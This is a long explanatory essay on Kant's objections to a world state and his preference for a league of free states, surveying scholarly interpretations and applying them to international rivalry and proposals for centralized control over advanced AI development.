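# Kant's objection to a world state and the danger of globally centralized control of AI

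## What did Kant mean by a state of nature, a world state and a federation?

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued that states living side by side without common law are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, and that they ought to leave it. He objected to a world state because he thought a single power over all of them would end in "soulless despotism" (8:367), and proposed a federation of free states instead. Lawless rivalry and unchecked central power are also the two main worries in current debates over who should control advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

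References such as 8:367 give the volume and page of the German Academy edition of Kant's works. The English translation is David Colclasure's, from *Toward Perpetual Peace and Other Writings on Politics, Peace, and History* (2008), edited by the Kant scholar Pauline Kleingeld.

### The essay and its occasion

In the spring of 1795 Prussia, Kant's own country, left the coalition of European monarchies fighting revolutionary France. King Frederick William II concluded the separate Peace of Basel on 5 April, and on 15 August Kant offered his essay *Toward Perpetual Peace* to the Königsberg publisher Nicolovius (Wood 1996, *Toward perpetual peace (1795)*). Under the treaty Prussia ceded territories west of the Lower Rhine, while Austria fought on until 1797 (Deutsches Historisches Museum, *The Peace of Basel, 1795*). The treaty also contained secret reservations, which Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's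 Theory of Peace*, connects with the first thing Kant forbids in the essay.

Plans for lasting peace were an established genre by the time Kant wrote his. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan, which he began to publish in 1713, proposed that the Christian rulers of Europe form a federation with a permanent senate, a court of arbitration and a common army, and reduce their own forces. Rousseau summarised it for a wider public, and Voltaire and Leibniz joined the debate. Kant took his title from the sign of a Dutch inn, which showed a graveyard above the words "To Perpetual Peace".

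Kant wrote the essay in the form of a treaty. Its six preliminary articles list what states must stop doing. They must not sign a peace while secretly reserving grounds for a future war, acquire another state by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, or take on debt to pay for foreign quarrels. They must not interfere by force in another state's constitution, or use assassins, poisoners or other methods of war that would make later trust impossible. They must also gradually abolish standing armies. Kant wants the secret reservations, the forcible interference and the treacherous methods of war to end immediately, and allows some delay with the rest (8:347). He argues that each standing army prompts neighbouring states to keep enlarging theirs without limit, until armed peace costs so much that a short war seems cheaper (8:345).

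Good behaviour of this kind only removes obstacles to peace, so Kant adds three definitive articles for establishing it. Every state shall have a republican constitution, international right shall rest on "the federalism of free states" (8:354), and foreigners shall have a right to hospitality. Kleingeld stresses that Kant thought peace required all three conditions but set no order for meeting them. Two supplements follow, the first on how nature, through war and trade, pushes people toward lawful relations. In the closing appendix, Kant proposes what is now called the publicity principle, which holds that an action affecting the rights of others is wrong if its guiding rule could not be made public without defeating itself.

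### The state of nature and the three levels of public right

A state of nature, in Kant's sense, is a condition in which persons or states have no common law, judge or enforcer, so that each is a standing threat to the others even when they are not fighting. If two farmers disagree about a boundary in a place with no courts, each has to act on his own view of where the line runs, and neither can be sure what the other will do, even if neither is greedy or violent. Kant thinks the ordinary rule that I may treat as an enemy only someone who has actively harmed me presupposes a legal order that protects us both. Outside such an order, my neighbour already harms me by being in a lawless condition, and I can require him either to enter a common legal order with me or to move away (8:349).

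Hobbes and Locke argued that people leave the state of nature because each of them gains by it. Kant's reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, is freedom for all persons in general, because without a public judge everyone is exposed to the private judgment of everyone else. His argument therefore does not depend on people being aggressive, although he thought they were. It also does not require the state of nature to have been a period of history.

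Kant uses "right" to mean the rules that limit each person's freedom so that it fits with everyone else's. Public right is the body of external laws that secures this, and it has three levels because people can affect one another in three ways.

Within a state, the law governs individuals. If someone takes the apples from a neighbour's tree, the neighbour can go to court, and the police will enforce the court's decision.

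International right governs how states deal with one another. Suppose two countries claim the same fishing ground. In Kant's Europe no court had authority over both, so a state could pursue its claim only by war, and Kant says victory "never determines right" (8:355). A peace treaty ends that war but leaves the state of war in place, because either side can find a pretext for the next one.

Cosmopolitan right, the third level, governs relations between states and foreigners. A traveller at a foreign airport may ask to come in. The officials may refuse, but they may not treat her with hostility while she behaves peacefully, or send her away if that would cause her death (8:358). Kleingeld infers from this a duty to give refugees in peril a safe haven. The right is only to visit, and this limit also protects the hosts. Kant uses it to condemn the European trading powers, for whom visiting a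 distant people meant conquering it.

### Republic and despotism

Kant classifies states by who holds supreme power (one person, a few, or all) and, separately, by how they use it (8:352), which gives six combinations. His "republic" is a way of using power, so reading it as a synonym for democracy causes much confusion. In a republic, those who make the laws are separate from those who carry them out. Under despotism, the same ruler makes the laws and executes them on his own authority, so that his private will takes the place of public law.

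| | One rules (autocracy) | A few rule (aristocracy) | All rule (democracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Republican** | Possible, and the easiest to reach by gradual reform | Possible, but harder to reach | Impossible |
| **Despotic** | Possible; the most tolerable despotism | Possible | Always the case |

A monarchy can be in the top row because the number of rulers doesn't determine a state's row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a king who issues laws in the name of the people's will while his ministers enforce them. Kant's own example is more guarded. He writes that Frederick II of Prussia "at least said" he was merely the highest servant of the state, which credits the king with the right principle without judging whether he followed it.

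Democracy is in the bottom row because Kant means by it a state in which the whole people both makes the laws and applies them to particular cases. When such a people decides against a citizen who disagrees, the "all" who decide are not actually all, and he has no separate body to turn to. Kant compares the two powers to the steps of a syllogism, in which the general rule in the first premise cannot also be the judgment that a given case falls under it. The objection does not apply to modern parliamentary democracies, which have elected legislators and a separate executive. Kant thought the best form of republic was one with an elected legislature, although he denied the vote to women and to anyone who depended on others for a living.

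Kant requires a republic to separate its powers and to have laws that the whole people could agree to. The second requirement is a test of a law's content and does not involve a vote. A law that gives hereditary privileges to one class fails, since those outside the class would have no reason to accept it. A war tax that falls fairly on everyone passes, even if the citizens oppose it, because the state may have legitimate reasons for the war that they do not know. The test is weaker than it may seem because Kant lets the sovereign judge whether a law passes.

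Despotism in this sense need not be cruel. Kant observes that few emperors ruled better than Titus and Marcus Aurelius, yet Titus left Domitian as his successor and Marcus Aurelius left Commodus (8:353). Both heirs were known to be unfit, and a good constitution would have kept them out. So a mild ruler with unchecked power is still a despot, and his people depend on who succeeds him.

### Four arrangements of the world's states

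Kant discusses four ways of ordering the world that are easy to confuse. The example of the two countries with the disputed fishing ground helps to tell them apart.

In a world of independent states with no union, each country is the judge in its own disputes. Two countries may bargain and even sign a fishing treaty, but if one breaks its word, the other's only recourse is force or the threat of it.

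A league of states is a voluntary union to keep peace and settle disputes, without power to coerce its members. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant describes it as a congress where delegates from each state submit complaints to mediation or arbitration. A state that loses a case can ignore the ruling or leave the league. Kant contrasts such a league with the United States of America, whose states are indissolubly united under a constitution (6:351).

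The American model comes closer to Kant's state of states, a federation with common coercive law over its member states, which he also calls a state of peoples or a world republic (8:357). In such a federation, both countries keep their own governments and domestic laws, but a common authority decides who may fish, and the loser has to comply. Kant never made clear who would enforce its decisions. It could be the other members acting together, or a separate force under the federation's command.

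Under a universal monarchy, one supreme power replaces the two countries and rules everyone, and one of its officials allots the fish. Despite the name, this power could have any form of government. Scholars disagree about how it must arise. Kleingeld thinks Kant means a single dominant state that absorbs the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant rejects any single state that rules all of humanity directly, which would include one formed peacefully.

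Today "world state" can mean either a universal monarchy or a state of states, and Kant judged the two quite differently. He feared universal monarchy but held that reason requires a state of states. He fell back on the league as a "negative surrogate" (8:357) because existing states do not want anything stronger.

Kant uses the German word *Bund* both for a union that can coerce its members and for one that cannot, and translators often write "federation" for either. In a 1784 essay he wanted a federation with a united power to back its laws, but in the 1790s he argued for a league, though he still called the stronger union the ideal. Wyrębska-Đermanović (2019), in *The World Republic, The State of States or The League of Nations?*, attributes the many contradictory readings to the vagueness of three successive texts. Where Kant's exact position matters, "league" and "state of states" are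 safer words than "federation". A world of many independent states, with or without a league among them, can be called a plural order.

### Why the question returns with AI

A few companies, and the handful of states in which they work, lead the development of the most capable AI systems. Several of these companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in nearly every field. Superintelligence would greatly exceed that ability. Whether and when anyone will build it is uncertain, but some people expect that the first to do so would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all others. If rivals believe this, each becomes a threat to the rest before anyone has done anything hostile, which is close to what Kant meant by a state of nature. He wrote that even if only one party can exercise physical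 influence on the other, the absence of a common law binding them already amounts to a state of war (8:349).

Some people therefore propose binding international control, such as a treaty with inspectors or one international body that alone may build the most powerful systems. Either would create a world authority, meaning a body whose decisions bind all states on some subject. Such an authority can be narrow and need not be a world state. Others fear that if superintelligence brings the power to dominate everyone, the people in charge of the only project allowed to build it might come to hold something like a universal monarchy, whatever limits the treaty had set on their office. But refusing all common control does not remove that danger, since a single firm or government that won the race to build superintelligence could reach the same position without a treaty.

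## Must states leave the international state of nature by creating a world authority?

Kant begins his case for common law among states by arguing that people who live near one another without a state have a duty to form one. He then asks how much of this reasoning applies to neighbouring states.

### From persons to states

The argument starts from each person's innate right to freedom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and reaches states in five steps.

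1. Every person has a right not to live at the mercy of someone else's choices.
2. Where people have no common judge, this right is insecure, even if all of them are "good-natured and justice-loving" (6:312).
3. Each person may therefore force his neighbours to join him under common law or move away.
4. States with no law above them stand to one another as those persons did. They harm one another "already through their proximity" (8:354), and a state can't move away.
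5. Each state therefore can and ought to demand that the others join it in a constitution similar to a civil one.

If states resembled persons in every relevant way, they would also have to set up a common authority with the power to enforce its laws, since that is the only way persons can leave their lawless condition. Any state or group of states would be entitled to force an unwilling neighbour to join. Kant's mature view is that reason requires such an authority but that nobody may force a state into it. Much of the debate over his consistency is about whether he can hold both claims.

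### Kant's position from 1784 to 1797

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant still treated states just like persons. He thought they should give up their lawless freedom and enter a federation in which even the smallest state would get its security from a united power and the laws of a united will, rather than from its own strength or its own judgment of its rights (8:24). Like Saint-Pierre, he trusted the enlightened self-interest of rulers to bring this about. He also thought that no state could perfect its own constitution until relations among states were lawful. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), cites a passage from Kant's anthropology lectures in which he supposed the process would take thousands of years.

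"Theory and Practice" (1793) is harder to place, because supporters of a league and supporters of a state of states can both quote it. Kant writes there that the misery of constant war must bring states, even against their will, into a cosmopolitan constitution (8:310). Since war itself is what compels them, this does not permit any state to conquer another for the sake of union. He then allows that a single commonwealth might threaten freedom by becoming despotic, in which case states should form a federation under a law of nations they have jointly agreed on (8:311). Soon afterwards he calls for public laws backed by a power to which every state would have to submit (8:312).

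In *Toward Perpetual Peace* Kant acknowledges that the comparison between states and persons holds only in part. Each state may demand that its neighbours join it, but what they form need not be a state of peoples (8:354). People without law "ought to emerge from this condition", but the same rule cannot hold for states under international right, because they already have a legal constitution inside their borders and have "outgrown" (8:355–356) any coercion by others to bring them under a wider legal constitution. The federation he proposes would protect its members' freedom without acquiring power of its own or subjecting them to public laws or coercion. It can grow if a powerful and enlightened people forms a republic and other states gather around it (8:356).

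The *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) gives a further reason for wanting more than this. Until states leave the state of nature, all their rights against one another are provisional, including rights to territory won in war. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* quotes at length the passage in which Kant says that these rights could become conclusive only in a universal union of states, like the union by which a people becomes a state. In the earlier example, the country that has fished the ground for a century may well be in the right, but no common court has confirmed its claim. Kant now thinks, however, that a universal union would be too large to govern and to protect its members. He therefore calls perpetual peace an unachievable idea, though he says that states can come continually closer to it and have a duty to do so (6:350). For the present he recommends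 a congress of states, which its members may dissolve at any time (6:351).

Kant thus keeps the ideal from 1784 to 1797 but changes his view of how to approach it. Kleingeld suggests that he may have had France in mind. The French republic imposed a constitution that Kant regarded as the right kind on unwilling territories, and most of the people it claimed to liberate resisted. In some places, such as the Dutch Republic in early 1795, many at first welcomed the French. The French example would explain why he could put his hope in an enlightened republic at the centre of a growing federation and still reject conquest as the means.

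### The puzzle at 8:357

Shortly after denying that anyone may force states under a common law, Kant writes that reason allows them only one way out of lawlessness, which is to give up their wild freedom, accept public binding laws, and form a state of peoples that would eventually include everyone. But states do not want this, and they reject in practice (*in hypothesi*) what is right in theory (*in thesi*). So he offers the league "instead of" a world republic. This "negative surrogate" holds back war but does not give its members a common law, and Kant admits that hostility could break out again at any time.

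Kant thought states were at fault for their reluctance to live under law with one another. In a footnote, he suggests that after giving thanks for a victory, a nation might well announce a day of repentance for the great sin that humanity keeps committing by refusing to do so.

The passage embarrasses Kant's admirers because it seems to conflict with "Theory and Practice," which he had written two years earlier. That essay attacked the claim that a principle may be right in theory but not work in practice. Kant refused to adjust what is right to what people are likely to do, yet here he seems to settle for a league instead of a world republic because governments would not accept anything stronger.

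The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas accused Kant of inconsistency in an essay for the bicentenary of *Toward Perpetual Peace*. As Kleingeld reports his argument, Kant's position is full of contradictions, and Kant's own principles should have led him to a federation with coercive powers. Habermas used this corrected version of Kant's theory to argue for turning the United Nations into a cosmopolitan democracy with stronger enforcement powers, a view he later changed. Other scholars, including Thomas Pogge, also find Kant inconsistent. Pogge calls Kant's account "extremely unsettled" and thinks Kant tries one argument after another to avoid the world state his theory commits him to.

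One way to defend Kant is to deny that he ever wanted a state of states. Thorpe (2019), in *Kant on the ‘Guarantee of Perpetual Peace’*, argues that Kant thought law could exist without a sovereign above it, and so could consistently want a rule of law among independent states. On this reading, Kant rejects a world state as undesirable in itself. This removes the puzzle but leaves Kant's sentence about what reason requires with little purpose. Moreover, the passage on which Thorpe mainly relies (8:367) argues against universal monarchy, which is different from a state of states.

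Another suggestion is that Kant thought a state of states was a contradiction in terms, because a state that accepts a superior stops being a state. This reading relies on his mention of a contradiction at 8:354. Kleingeld points out that if Kant believed this, he would have had no reason to add that states do not want a state of states, since it would be impossible whatever they wanted. In her view, the contradiction lies in merging all states into one, because international right is the law between separate states and would then have no relations to govern.

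### Kleingeld's defence of voluntary entry

At 8:357, Kant writes that a world republic cannot restrain states because they do not want one, and that only a league can. Kleingeld begins her own answer by noting that he does not tell his readers to give up the idea of a world republic or claim that states will never want one. On this reading, the league is the first step and the world republic remains the goal.

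She still has to explain why it should matter that states are unwilling, since Kant lets people force an unwilling neighbour out of the state of nature and under law. Her explanation is that persons without a state have no law to lose, whereas states do. Kant holds that any legal order is better than none, so even a harsh state improves on the condition it replaces. In his drafts for the essay, he wrote that states may resist anyone who tries to force them into a state of states, because public law already exists within them but not among persons in the state of nature (23:168).

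If every state had the right to compel the others to join a world authority, the strongest state or group of states would set the terms, and the strongest might not be the most just. They might abolish the elected legislature of a small republic whose laws were better than their own. The move to a global legal order would then destroy law that people already had.

Kleingeld's argument does not depend on this risk, however. If bad results were the only objection, just republics could force a brutal dictatorship into their federation, because its people would gain rights. She thinks Kant rules this out too. Kant sees a state as a union of persons under laws that, ideally, they give themselves, so an outsider who imposes membership takes a decision that belongs to them, even if he means well. They may want to be rid of their dictator and still not want to join this federation on these terms.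 Kleingeld compares this to a government that frees a woman from an abusive husband and then assigns her a new one it believes is decent. She also points to attempts by revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States to bring their own version of republican or democratic government to peoples who had lived under despots and who did not accept it.

A state that stays out can still be failing in its duty, since Kant thinks that states ought to join a league. But no one may force it in, whether its government wants to protect its citizens' self-rule or is merely attached to its own power. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant therefore recognises a duty to seek common law but denies that other states have the right to enforce that duty.

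The last part of the defence explains how a league could lead to a federation with enforceable laws. With less war, states can spend less on arms and more on education, and citizens have more room to reform their own governments. Republics become more common, and their citizens, who would have to fight and pay for a war, are slower to start one. As people in different countries come to agree on principles such as human rights and republican government, they may choose to create a federation. Kleingeld adds that they would need one even if every state were a peaceful republic, because honest parties also disagree and need someone with authority to decide between them.

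This is a good answer to Habermas's original charge. Kant does not lower the ideal, and he has a principled reason for refusing the quick way to it. But the answer leaves him with a duty of right that nobody may enforce, which fits awkwardly with the connection he generally makes between right and the authority to coerce (6:231). If I owe you money, for example, a court may make me pay. Kleingeld could reply that states have no common court, and that each would-be enforcer would act on its own view of justice. Yet persons in the state of nature have no common court either, and Kant lets them use force. So the argument depends entirely on the law that already exists inside each state, and it is weaker where there is less of that law.

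In *The Kantian Federation*, Caranti disputes the assumption, made by Kleingeld and others, that states could hand some powers to a federation and keep the rest. He argues that this fails for the power that matters most to peace, as Kant saw, because a state that no longer decides alone on the use of force against outsiders is no longer sovereign, whatever other powers it keeps. On this view, Kant preferred a league because the alternative was for all states to merge into one. Caranti accepts that Kant kept hoping states would one day freely choose a larger union, but doubts that they could do so without violating the rights of citizens who oppose it. A majority in a republic may decide many things for the minority, but calling the union voluntary does not settle whether the majority may also vote the republic out of existence.

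### Carson's proposal that the great powers compel the rest

Most of Kant's critics who want an enforceable federation would let states join and leave as they like, which Kant never allowed persons in the state of nature to do. Thomas Carson instead extends Kant's treatment of persons to states in "Perpetual Peace: What Kant Should Have Said" (1988). As Kleingeld presents his view, a world government needs neither democracy in its member states nor the consent of all of them. Agreement among the great powers, or among all the nuclear powers, would be enough, and they could then compel everyone else to join. Carson gives this government enough military force to defeat any national army while it is being set up, and a far-reaching intelligence service. He relies on rules to prevent a military takeover.

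The argument for the proposal is strong. A nuclear war among a few states would kill people everywhere, including citizens of states that had joined no alliance. If every state must consent, one government can keep the whole world in danger by refusing. Someone who thinks individuals may force a dangerous neighbour to accept law will ask why several billion people should have to wait for that government's consent.

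Kleingeld answers that the method is already despotic. A few heavily armed states would write the constitution, and all others would accept it because they could not resist. Citizens who had made their own laws would then live under laws that others had made, whatever those laws contained. Carson's rules against a takeover do not remove this worry, because the body with the power to break them would also control the only strong army.

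Kant's argument does not rule out everything in Carson's plan. If the great powers agree on limits for themselves, each joins willingly, which is how Kant expects a league to begin. His objection applies when they force the agreement on states that had no part in it. Compelling a state to join also differs from stopping it from doing something that threatens others. Carson's argument is appealing mostly because dangerous acts need to be stopped, but that need does not show that states may govern another state once they have stopped it.

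### Gentz's objection that a league is redundant

Carson thinks Kant demands too much consent. Friedrich Gentz, a German political writer, argued in 1800 that an agreement resting on consent achieves nothing. As Kleingeld quotes him, a free treaty among states holds only as long as no signatory has "both the will and the power to break it". If no state wanted to break the peace, there would be peace without the treaty, and the treaty would not stop a state that was strong enough and wanted to break it.

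R. Latta of the University of Glasgow makes the same point in his preface to the 1903 English translation of Kant's *Perpetual Peace*, and even credits it to Kant. He writes that treaties between independent nations bind only until one side finds it useful to denounce them. He quotes the philosopher D. G. Ritchie, who held that war between independent nations would end only when they stopped being independent. Later critics cited the League of Nations as an example, since states that had turned to aggression in the 1930s left it.

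Kleingeld concedes that Kant said almost nothing about how the league would work and that he expected it to fail at times. But she thinks Gentz should compare how often states fight when there is a league with how often they would fight without one. A standing congress gives disputing governments a mediator and an agreed procedure, without which they may slide into a war that neither wants. Wars that a league prevents leave much less trace in history than wars it fails to prevent, so a list of failures is poor evidence of how well it works. Even a league that only delays or shortens wars lets the slower improvement within states continue.

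That reply works better for disputes over fishing grounds than for weapons of enormous power. Kleingeld's account relies on the league having time to recover after a war and try again. If a single breach could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, the league might not get a second attempt. Gentz's objection is then much harder to answer, because a league that fails in only one dispute out of a hundred may still have failed altogether.

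However, Kant's own formula suggests a partial remedy. A treaty breaks when a member has both the will and the power to break it, so reducing members' power can make an agreement safer even if nobody can vouch for their will. His demand that states gradually abolish their standing armies works this way, and Kleingeld notes that members of the League of Nations did not meet it. A government without a standing army needs time to build one, and its neighbours can use that time to respond.

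### Are states that race to build AI in a state of nature?

States that race to build dangerous AI are in Kant's state of nature if their systems can do serious damage across borders, whether by design or by accident. No court with authority over all of these states decides which systems are too dangerous to build or whether a developer has tested one properly, so each government is the judge in its own case. If two governments each fear that the other is a year away from a system that could disable its defences, each has a reason to go faster and take fewer precautions, even if neither intends to attack, because each has only its own estimate of the other to rely on.

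Kant considers hoarded riches as well as armies. Other states would see a hoard as a threat of war and would feel forced to strike first, he writes, "if it were not for the difficulty of assessing" how rich the state really is (8:345). He supposes that this ignorance keeps the neighbours calm. Ignorance about AI could have the opposite effect, because a government that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is may assume the worst.

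On Kant's argument, the wrong lies in carrying on without common rules or any readiness to accept them, not in the research itself. A state that builds no advanced AI but rejects every common rule on principle also falls short. A state that has sincerely offered to accept common limits, and whose rival has refused, is in a better position. Kant writes that a neighbour who has asked for a guarantee of peace and not received it may treat the other as an enemy (8:349). Two states may therefore compete in the same AI race while only one is to blame for the lack of rules.

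Kant's argument applies only partly to the AI race. States were in a state of nature long before AI, so the argument gives them a general duty to leave it rather than a special duty about AI, though dangerous AI makes neglecting that duty more harmful. Relations among states are also not wholly lawless today. Kleingeld mentions the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and the International Criminal Court as steps toward more binding structures. Much of the race is also between companies. Two firms in the same country already have a common legislature over them, and if they race without safety rules, that legislature has failed to act. It can correct this without an international body, although a government may hesitate to restrain its own firms while foreign firms keep racing.

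### What the duty requires and what it does not license

Kant calls peace an immediate duty (8:356), so states may not wait until a world republic is possible before pursuing it. For AI, this would first require states to propose and negotiate common rules about the most dangerous kinds of development. Under Kant's idea of legal equality within a state, nobody may place another person under a legal obligation without also submitting to a law that could bind him in the same way (8:350). Extended to states, this principle suggests that the leading AI powers may not write limits for everyone else and exempt themselves.

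The rules would also need arbitration. Suppose one government suspects that another is secretly training a system that both have agreed not to build. Without a common procedure, it can rely only on its own intelligence service. Under an arbitration clause, experts from neutral countries could examine the evidence and give a ruling. In a league the accused state could ignore that ruling, which is Gentz's point. But the ruling would give other governments a better reason to act than a rival's accusation, and it could also clear a state that had kept the agreement.

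Whether the duty extends to creating a world authority depends on how that authority comes about. Kleingeld's reading allows states to give an institution binding powers over dangerous AI, provided they join willingly. She tentatively suggests that global institutions should gain new powers only through fully democratic processes. Caranti's argument calls for more caution. If the most capable AI became the main instrument of war, a state that gave up control of it would give up the power he thinks it must keep to remain a state. Even an agreement limited to AI could then transfer a great deal of sovereignty.

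The duty does not permit states to force others to join. If a few states with a lead in AI agreed on a regime among themselves, they may not threaten the rest into joining. Nor may they overthrow a government to install one that would sign, since Kant forbids forcible interference in another state's constitution. He also rules out wars of punishment, because one state is not the superior of another (8:347).

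Milder pressure is harder to judge. Members of an agreement might refuse to sell advanced chips to states outside it. Kant's right of hospitality covers only the attempt to make contact, and he thinks China and Japan acted wisely when they restricted European traders (8:359), so a refusal to trade is not in itself a wrong. Yet a government that faces economic ruin may have as little choice as one that faces an invasion, and Kant gives no rule for when pressure becomes compulsion.

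Kant is also divided about self-defence. *Toward Perpetual Peace* dismisses the idea of a right to war, while the *Metaphysics of Morals*, as Caranti notes, takes seriously the view that states may defend themselves and even strike first (6:346). A government that destroyed a rival's data centre might appeal to that later text. Even if the appeal succeeded, the attacker would gain no right to rule its rival or bring it into a federation. It would also have judged its own case, and the two states would still have no shared law.

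## Why did Kant expect a world state to become despotic?

Besides limiting the use of coercion to bring states under a common power, Kant predicted that such a power would become despotic. He made this prediction in two short passages, neither of which gives a full argument, so scholars disagree about his reasons.

### What the passages claim

In "Theory and Practice" (1793), Kant argues that war must drive states under a common constitution. He then raises the possibility that universal peace of this kind would endanger freedom even more than war does, by leading to "the most fearful despotism", as has happened more than once "with states that have grown too large" (8:310, Cambridge Edition translation, quoted in Fang). He gives no examples of such states. In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), Fang stresses that the passage is conditional. On his reading, Kant claims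 that a world state runs a greater risk of despotism than other states and that its despotism would be the worst, but not that it must be despotic.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant writes that even the state of war among separate states is better than their merging into a universal monarchy. He argues that "laws increasingly lose their force as the borders of a government are extended", and that a soulless despotism, after destroying "the seeds of good", finally declines into anarchy (8:367).

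Kant makes three claims in that sentence. The first is that laws bind people less as the territory grows. The second is that despotism destroys the seeds of good, so its subjects lose whatever might have allowed them to improve their condition, though Kant does not explain what these seeds are. The third is that the despotism will not last. None of these claims implies the next. Weak laws might leave the provinces to run themselves, and a despotism that had broken its subjects' spirit might survive for centuries.

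A ruler may still have soldiers when his laws no longer bind his own officials. A governor a month's journey from the capital then decides cases as he likes, and the people he governs have no law to hold against him. Fang argues that Kant's earlier essays use "despotism" for this condition as well as for the one in which settled laws exist but express only the ruler's private will. In the later *Anthropology*, as Fang notes, Kant defines despotism as law and force without freedom, and barbarism as force with neither freedom nor law (7:330).

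Kant's claim that a world monarchy would fall into anarchy matters more to his argument than it seems to. He prefers lawlessness among states to a world monarchy, even though he holds that any legal order is better than none. By that principle, even a harsh world monarchy should be an improvement. Part of the explanation is that states already have internal law that they could lose. The rest may be that a world monarchy could not maintain its own law either. If it collapsed, people would have no state at all, and so would be worse off than when they lived in separate states that threatened one another.

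In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that a universal union of states, which he thinks reason requires, would be too large to govern and to protect its members (6:350). Several smaller unions would not help, as Kleingeld summarises it, because they would bring back war between them. The problem Kant describes there is weakness, and he does not mention despotism. He also uses size as an argument against universal monarchy (8:367), but he predicts soulless despotism only for universal monarchy.

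### A danger that every state shares

Kant writes in *Idea for a Universal History* (1784) that a human being needs a master to restrain him, but the master is also human and needs a master himself (8:23). He adds in *Toward Perpetual Peace* that holding power corrupts a person's judgment (8:369). Every state is therefore in some danger of despotism, and Kant did not think the rulers of a world state would be worse people than other rulers.

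Kant was nevertheless hopeful about separate states. He writes that even "a nation of devils" could solve the problem of founding a state, if they had understanding and arranged their institutions so that their selfish aims checked one another (8:366). He also thought that a despotic monarchy could become a republic through gradual reform. This makes his pessimism about a world state harder to understand, because a world state could presumably use the same institutions and reforms. A good explanation has to identify either a fault that grows with scale or a safeguard that separate states have and a world state lacks. The four main explanations in the literature concern size, conquest, the loss of rivals and the decay of public debate.

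### Size

The explanation closest to Kant's wording starts from two premises. The first is that a government rules by law only if officials everywhere apply the same laws and the centre can correct those who do not. The second is that correction becomes harder as distances and populations grow. A world state would have the greatest distances and the largest population, so its laws would be the weakest. This leads to despotism only if rulers and officials would govern by arbitrary commands where the laws are weak. Kant does not state this third premise, but it would explain why he moves so quickly from weak laws to despotism.

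Kleingeld notes that Kant was echoing a widely held view when he expected a world state to become despotic. Fang reports that critics such as Habermas and Pogge think this expectation reflects his limited historical experience. In 1795 most orders travelled overland no faster than a horse, and the government of a large empire might hear of an official's misconduct only months later.

Large federations refute the strict version of Kant's claim. India alone has more people under one constitution than the whole world had in Kant's lifetime, and its courts can strike down the acts of officials in distant states. The United States was a partial counterexample even in Kant's day. It was already large by European standards, and Kleingeld observes that Kant mentions it without criticising its creation.

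But the federations do not show that size is harmless. They divide power between levels of government, which may be why they work, and later cosmopolitans propose the same remedy for the whole world. They also have neighbours and rivals, which a world state would not. Some very large states have been despotic, as have many tiny ones. Kant's own evidence is no better. The obvious candidates for states that had "grown too large", such as the Roman Empire, had grown mostly by conquest, so nobody can tell whether size or conquest harmed them.

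Ingeborg Maus ties the argument to democracy. As Fang quotes her, Kant's view of how large a state should be depends only on the territory "compatible with democracy". A large state would then be dangerous even with efficient officials, because its citizens would have little share in making its laws. Fang objects that Kant does not treat democracy as the opposite of despotism, and in 1795 he even thinks that a democracy without separated powers is always despotic. Maus can find some support in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant calls autocracy the form of state most conducive to despotism (6:339) and describes a true republic as one in which citizens act through deputies (6:341). But these remarks concern who makes the laws, and Kant does not connect them with territory.

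### Conquest

Kleingeld takes "universal monarchy" to mean an empire built by one dominant state, so on this reading the warning at 8:367 concerns conquest. According to Fang, Arthur Ripstein similarly interprets Kant's worry about soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism.

Kant writes that a state is a society of human beings whom nobody else may command or dispose of, and that annexing it treats it like a tree grafted onto another, although it has roots of its own (8:344). On this explanation, a power that had annexed every state would be despotic from the beginning, whatever its size and however well its offices worked, because it would rule people who had never had any part in its laws.

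The surrounding text gives this reading some support. Kant speaks of a power that "overgrows" the others and says that every state, or its leader, would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the entire world. Kleingeld also cites a note in Kant's book on religion, where Kant calls the fusion of states harmful because it is "premature", coming before people have become morally better (6:123). If the harm comes from bad timing, it need not affect a union that peoples choose when they are ready.

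Fang replies that how a state began does not determine how it is governed now. Kant concedes that civil society has usually begun with violence (6:339), and in an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* he even says that a society under law can be expected to begin only by force. Yet he expects states that began this way to reform themselves. If the descendants of a conquered people can become free citizens of a republic, anyone who expects a world state to be despotic only because it would arise by conquest has to explain why the people of a conquered world could not eventually do the same.

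The conquest reading has a serious gap. It shows why founding a universal monarchy would be wrong, but it doesn't explain why the monarchy would stay despotic. It also doesn't account for Kant's reason at 8:367, which concerns how far a government extends and doesn't mention how it acquired its territory.

The dispute, however, is partly about which kind of world state Kant means. Kleingeld denies that a state of states is more likely to be despotic than its members in order to explain why nobody may force states into a federation. She does not deny that a universal monarchy would be despotic. Fang reads Kant's warning as covering any single world state, including one that peoples create freely.

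Fang cites Franz Bosbach's history of the term "universal monarchy" for support. In the eighteenth century the term meant a supreme power in Europe that was entitled, or thought itself entitled, to intervene coercively in the affairs of all states. Such a power did not need a king, so Fang concludes that Kant means any world state, with or without one. Bosbach's definition supports the point about kings but does not fully support Fang's conclusion, because a power that intervenes in the affairs of states leaves those states in existence. The definition therefore fits a dominant state better than a government that has replaced all the others. Read literally, it might even cover the federation with coercive law that Kant says reason demands (8:357).

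The passage in "Theory and Practice" supports Fang more, because there the misery of war pushes states into a common constitution without any conqueror, and Kant still fears despotism. But the arrangement he tells states to avoid is a commonwealth "under a single head" (8:310), and Kleingeld can reply that a federation of self-governing republics is different. Neither passage settles what Kant would have said about such a federation, and at 6:350 he objects only that it would be too large to work.

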